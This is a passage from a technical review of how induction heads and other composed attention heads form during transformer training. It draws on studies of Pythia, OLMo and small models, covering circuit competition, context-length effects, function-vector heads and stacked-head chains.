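In a two-layer model with one head per layer, only one pair of heads can form the circuit. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when more than one pair can form it. They generalised the symmetry argument to deeper models and a wider class of tasks. They then trained three-layer models with one head per layer, in which the circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

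Musat and colleagues tested whether the pair with the largest starting weights wins by varying how strongly layer 2 initially read from layer 1, and layer 3 from layer 2. The pair in layers 2 and 3 did tend to win when its own connection started strong. But the pair in layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a strong initial connection between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use. The pair in layers 1 and 2 needed both connections to start strong, including the one used by the competing pair in layers 2 and 3.

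The likely reason is that some of these circuits help each other. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 is compatible with the one in layers 1 and 3 because both can use the same previous-token head in layer 1. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both because it needs layer 2 to look back one position instead. If it starts out strong, it can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which lets the one in layers 1 and 2 become dominant. The training curves seem to fit this account, but Musat and colleagues offer it as an interpretation of their experiments and haven't proved it.

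If three heads already interact this much, predicting from starting weights which of a language model's hundreds of heads will win looks very hard. Şahin and colleagues did find that some future induction heads had a small advantage at initialization. That advantage may not decide the outcome, because a head's chances also depend on what other heads are learning.

Memorisation can also weaken the training signal for a circuit. Musat and colleagues proved that once a model has memorised common associations, the induction circuit gets a training signal only from examples where those associations give the wrong answer. Suppose 10% of queries involve rare tokens, and 10% of the rest have an unusual answer. The signal for induction then falls to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$ of its original strength.

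### Does previous-token attention come last?

In the derivation above, $\alpha$ emerges last. But in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads began to form about 2,000 steps before the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rose. In two Pythia models, a previous-token head also formed before induction behaviour appeared.

Much of this conflict comes from comparing weights with attention patterns. Dividing the equation for $\alpha$ by the one for $\beta$ and integrating from zero gives an exact relation between them:

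$$\beta^2 = 2\alpha + \frac{e^\alpha - 1}{N-1}$$

This makes it possible to calculate what each layer's attention would look like at any point in training. For 16 pairs:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Label's attention to its item | Query's attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5% | 3% |
| 3.4 | 3.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 4.8 | 4.3 | 81% | 50% |
| 5.6 | 5.4 | 90% | 81% |

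So $\beta$ reaches 1/2 before $\alpha$ does, but the first layer's *attention* sharpens well before the second layer's, because the second layer can't attend sharply until the first layer's output carries a clear signal. Someone who recorded only attention patterns in this model would see the previous-token head form first.

In the model, therefore, a connection forms in the weights first, followed by previous-token attention and then induction attention. Hoogland and colleagues observed the same order in their one run, although the early composition there may have served another purpose.

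The Pythia models still don't fit, because their K-composition scores rose after previous-token attention, though a modest earlier rise could have occurred between the widely spaced checkpoints. A difference in task could explain this. In the proof, looking back one position is useless unless a later layer uses the result. In ordinary text, the previous token also helps to predict common phrases, so a head can learn to attend to it for that reason alone. Elhage and colleagues found a head that attended to the current or previous token in a one-layer model, where no later layer could use its output.

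Initialization is a less likely explanation. If the second layer began with a strong match, the first layer could learn early, as it does in the proof by Nichani and colleagues. But K-composition in both Pythia models started at the level expected by chance, so neither appears to have begun with a strong match. A direct test would be to train on the minimal task with added sequences in which the preceding item is useful by itself. If $\alpha$ then grew before $\beta$, the task would account for the order in Pythia.

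*What needs to go right for an induction head?* found that clamping previous-token attention to be perfect barely changed the timing. In the minimal model, however, fixing $w$ at 1 would shorten the wait for $\beta$ from about $N^2$ to about $N$, a large reduction for long contexts. But the clamped model's sequences had only two pairs each. With $N = 2$, uniform attention already copies the right item into its label at a third of full strength, so perfect attention can strengthen the signal only threefold. Repeating the clamp with 16 or 32 pairs would test the theory much better.

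### Do longer contexts slow learning?

The proof implies that doubling the context quadruples the number of updates, but in the language models that Aoyama and colleagues studied, doubling it cut the number by about 35%.

The difference between the two results can't be explained by the choice to count updates instead of tokens. Counted in tokens, both results show training increasing with context length, but by very different amounts. The language models needed about 30% more tokens when the context doubled. The proof implies about eight times as many, since the model would need four times as many updates on sequences twice as long.

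It matters more where in the sequence the model has to make predictions. The minimal model makes one prediction, at the end of the sequence, when the context is longest. A language model also makes many predictions with a short context, where finding the right position is easy.

Suppose the minimal model had to answer a question after every pair. The signal for $\beta$ from a question after $n$ pairs is proportional to about $1/n^2$. The average over all $N$ questions would fall roughly as $1/N$, because the early questions supply most of the signal. Doubling the context would then roughly double the wait instead of quadrupling it. This would remove much of the disagreement, but longer contexts would still slow learning.

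The proof also leaves out the noise in ordinary training. It averages each update over every possible sequence, so extra tokens can't make the update more accurate, as they can in language model training.

Repetition could explain the rest of the difference. Musat and colleagues proved that if the relevant pair appears $b$ times among many others, the signal for the induction circuit is $b$ times stronger. The minimal task shows each pair only once, but in natural text a pair recurs as the context gets longer. If the number of copies grew in proportion to the context length, the pair would keep the same share of the context. But the theorem keeps $b$ fixed as the context grows, so applying it to natural text is an extrapolation.

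Results from a task closer to the proof support these explanations. In the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, which also has one answer per sequence, the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, close to the predicted power of 2. Their model didn't start at zero and trained more than three numbers, so the proof's simplifications alone don't explain the slowdown. Training this model to answer after every pair, with and without repeated pairs, would show how much each difference contributes to the faster learning in language models.

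## Other kinds of composition: do they form at the same time?

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that during the phase change a model may be learning to link its layers in general, so that many composed heads form together. Induction heads would then stand out mainly because researchers had a test for them.

This matters most for large models, which have more heads and could form kinds of Q- and K-composition that a small model has too few heads to form. Above some size, these other heads might together account for more of the improvement in using context than induction heads do.

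If the hypothesis is right, other heads that depend on earlier heads should appear in the same window, with little composition before it and few new kinds of composed heads after it. In a weaker version, the first connections only make later ones easier to learn, so other composed heads can form afterwards.

Two earlier results count against the strong version. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through a phase change even though it had no earlier head whose output it could read. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, K-composition scores rose thousands of steps before induction heads formed. Neither result shows what other composed heads do during the phase change.

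To show that a connection between two heads formed, researchers have to measure it in the weights or break it, at checkpoints from before and after the new behaviour appears. Knowing when the behaviour appeared isn't enough, because a head can change what it does without reading anything new from an earlier head.

### Function-vector heads appear later

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates, in 12 language models. For seven of the models, Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they also examined eight training checkpoints.

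To score a head, they averaged its output over prompts that each contained ten examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head's output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

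In all seven models, induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads near step 16,000. At 2.1 million tokens per step, these points correspond to about 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Eight checkpoints are too few to date either change precisely. One of the paper's captions describes the function-vector rise as only slightly later.

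The gap is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks, because the score measures the effect of a head's output, not what the head takes as input. The score also depends on the rest of the model. A head can't make "Paris" more likely until the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France and later layers can use the head's output. A head might therefore carry information about the task long before its score rises.

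Some function-vector heads also began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found many heads whose induction scores were high early in training, then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and none that changed in the opposite direction. A head that switched from induction to function vectors may have kept its connection to a previous-token head and changed only what it writes. In that case, the composition would have formed during the phase change and the new behaviour later, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

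Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism and helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the HAPAX experiment showed that function-vector heads can form without the usual burst of induction heads. Alternatively, a single head might implement both mechanisms, and its induction score might fall because it splits its attention between them. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still harms performance a lot.

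Neither explanation identifies the earlier heads that function-vector heads read from. In the model that Kapl and colleagues grew, the early layer duplications that disrupted prefix matching also temporarily lowered function-vector scores. This may mean both types of head depend on other layers, but duplication changes too much at once to show which connections matter.

Yin and Steinhardt's removal experiments are also relevant to the concern about large models. The researchers removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by examples only about as much as removing random heads did, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

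The result was different for the in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues used to define the phase change. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this score than function-vector heads. The difference shrank as models got larger, as we'd expect if other heads become more important with scale. But the experiment used fully trained models, so it can't show which heads caused the improvement during the phase change.

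### Other late changes

Even the two induction heads in the small model that Wang and colleagues studied formed several thousand steps apart.

Long training runs also contain abrupt changes well after the phase change. In OLMo 1B, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens, but Xu found that the share of heads acting as attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion. In OLMoE, induction heads were already present at the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and half the heads had become sinks by about 419 billion.

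*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that retrieval heads, which find and copy relevant information from a long text, became more common even later in OLMo-2's training. Their number stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. This was one training run, so the timing may depend on its data or learning-rate schedule.

These changes show that a model's attention can reorganise more than once, but not that new composition formed, because a head can attend to the first token without using another head's output. Sinks may still depend on earlier layers in practice, since none appeared in the bottom two layers of Xu's three models at any checkpoint. Xu suggests that sinks can't form until earlier layers have moved some information between positions.

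### Heads that pick the right name

The timing of the heads behind indirect object identification fits the hypothesis better. In this task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models do this with a chain of heads:

1. Induction heads, and in some models duplicate-token heads, detect the repeated name.
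2. S-inhibition heads read this information and write a signal that steers later attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

Copy-suppression heads also help by lowering the logit of the repeated name. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change. Copy-suppression heads appeared over a similar period, though at different speeds in different models. So did successor heads, which continue series such as days of the week.

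Public Pythia checkpoints from this period are about 2 billion tokens apart, so only about four fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. That is too few to tell whether the heads in the chain formed together or one after another.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to test whether the heads read from each other. They replaced the outputs of one group of heads with those from a prompt with the names swapped, but let the change reach the prediction only through a chosen later group. They compared the effect of this change with that of changing every component the later group could read from. The expected connections generally accounted for more than half of the total effect.

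This is good evidence of composition, but the tests covered only checkpoints where all the parts of the circuit had already appeared, so they show that the connections persisted but not when they began. For induction heads, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* did follow the connection through training in two Pythia models.

| Head type in Pythia | Approximate tokens when it appeared | Evidence that it read an earlier head at that point |
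|---|---|---|
| induction | 2 billion | K-composition rose in the same window |
| successor | about the same time | none |
| name-mover | 2–8 billion | path patching, but only after the circuit had formed |
| copy-suppression | similar to name-mover | none |
| function-vector | 34 billion | none |

Adhikari's small models show which kinds of composition a simplified version of this task can produce. One model had two layers with one head each. Adhikari removed each kind of composition by subtracting the first layer's output from the input that the second layer's head used to compute its queries, keys or values.

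Removing Q-composition lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, V-composition by 93 and K-composition by 27. According to the paper's abstract, the model composes mainly through queries and keys, but these results point to queries and values. Without Q-composition, accuracy is near zero, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The model therefore seems to output the wrong name consistently, so the first layer's contribution to the query probably determines which name it outputs.

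This model therefore learned to compose differently from a standard induction circuit, which relies mainly on keys. Composition may not have been necessary, since a one-layer model with two heads also solved the task. Adhikari suggests that training finds a composed solution more easily than one in which the two layers work separately. If so, composition isn't always a difficult step that delays learning. But Adhikari examined only finished models, so the experiment doesn't show when any of the three kinds of composition forms.

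### Three learning phases, but one clear connection

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied a task that a model can't solve by copying. Each sequence showed four items with their labels, followed by a different item to label, and used one of three possible assignments of labels to items. The model had to infer the assignment from the examples, then recall the last item's label under it.

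Researchers trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each, followed by a small MLP that chose the label. The model's accuracy rose in three jumps, and its attention patterns changed with each jump.

| Accuracy | First-layer head | Second-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | last item attends to itself | last item attends to itself |
| about 75% | last item attends to the labels | last item attends to itself |
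| 100% | each label attends to its item | last item attends to the labels |

At first the model ignores the examples and guesses among the labels it has memorised for the last item. In the middle phase it uses the labels in the examples, but not which item each belongs to. A simpler version with two assignments shows why this helps. If there are $K$ items and each has a different label, the last item has two candidate labels. The wrong candidate belongs to one of the other $K-1$ items under the current assignment, so it appears among the four examples with probability $4/(K-1)$. The model can then rule it out. Otherwise it has to guess, which gives an accuracy of

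$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to this strategy matched the formula almost exactly.

In the middle phase, the first head writes information about the labels at the last position, where the MLP can read it directly, so the new behaviour doesn't require a new connection between the heads. The final phase does seem to require one, because a label's own vector doesn't show which item it came with. When the second head attends to the labels, it has to use what the first head wrote there. This connection is probably V-composition, although Minegishi and colleagues measured only attention patterns and did not break the connection to check.

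The earlier phases also aren't necessary for the last one. A model restricted to the final phase's attention patterns from the start reached 100% accuracy in a single jump.

The same setup produced an ordinary induction circuit in a single phase when there was only one assignment and the answer was available in the examples. But that was a separate run, so it can't show whether the two circuits would form together in one model.

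With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A language model's smooth loss curve after the phase change is therefore only weak evidence that no new circuits are forming.

### Chains of more than two heads

Longer chains provide a clearer test, because each new head has to use the output of earlier ones. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) extends the induction task to chains of facts. For example, the model has to work out where Charlie lives, given that Alice lives in Switzerland, Bob lives with Alice and Charlie lives with Bob. The number of links is $D$, and $D = 1$ is ordinary induction.

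Muşat proved that, under a simplified model of attention, a transformer needs at least

$$\log_3(2D)$$

layers. The proof assumes that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, such as the same token. At the start, each position holds two neighbouring pieces of the chain. In each layer, it can join its stretch to those on either side, so after $t$ layers it holds at most $3^t + 1$ pieces. The last position needs $2D + 1$ pieces to reach the answer.

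The bound is loose, since it allows a single layer for $D = 1$, while induction needs two. The last position is at one end of the chain and can extend its stretch in only one direction. Accounting for this gives the stricter condition $3^t \geq 4D + 1$, which requires two layers for one link and three layers for three to six links.

Having enough layers did not guarantee learning. Muşat trained 64 models, with one to eight layers, to output only the last token of a three-link chain, and all of them failed. Another 64 had to output every token in a five-link chain, and all of them made progress on the first token before the second, and so on along the chain.

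Muşat then followed the heads in a 24-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs, trained on four-link chains. The model learned slowly for about 450 of its 800 passes through the data. An induction circuit then appeared abruptly in layers 14 and 21. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 reused this circuit to find the next token in the chain. The heads in layers 23 and 24 then extended the chain further, though the layer 24 head formed much later than the layer 23 head.

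The dates come from attention patterns, which are good evidence of composition here because every sequence used new random vectors. The model couldn't memorise the links, so a later head could find its target only by using the tokens that earlier heads had retrieved. Removing individual attention paths from the finished models also caused large errors, though removing the first useful head in each model did less damage.

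The order depended on what the training rewarded, because the model received a separate signal for each link. Learning can look different on *two-hop* tasks, which have two links. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), a three-layer transformer learned slowly for about 400 steps, then went through one abrupt transition around step 800. The accuracy curve doesn't show whether all its connections formed at that point or a last one completed a chain that was already partly in place.

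### How far the hypothesis survives

The strong version of the hypothesis is not a general law, because Muşat's model learned new connections one after another. In language models, it is doubtful but still untested. Function-vector heads are the best candidate for composition that forms late, but nobody has shown that their connections do form late. The name-picking heads appear close enough to the phase change to fit the hypothesis, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the two happen at the same time.

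The weaker version fits the evidence better, except that later heads seem to reuse a specific circuit rather than a general ability to compose. In Muşat's work, later heads build on an induction circuit. S-inhibition heads in Pythia read from induction heads, and some function-vector heads used to be induction heads. If so, induction heads matter partly because other circuits depend on them, though HAPAX suggests that function-vector heads can also develop another way.

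The strong version predicts that most of the connections that ever form between heads will rise above chance during the phase change. Researchers could test this directly by measuring Q-, K- and V-composition between every pair of heads at closely spaced checkpoints. To test the reuse explanation, they could block induction heads from forming and see whether name-mover heads are delayed. If name-mover heads formed on time and still read from other heads, they would not need an existing induction circuit to learn to compose.
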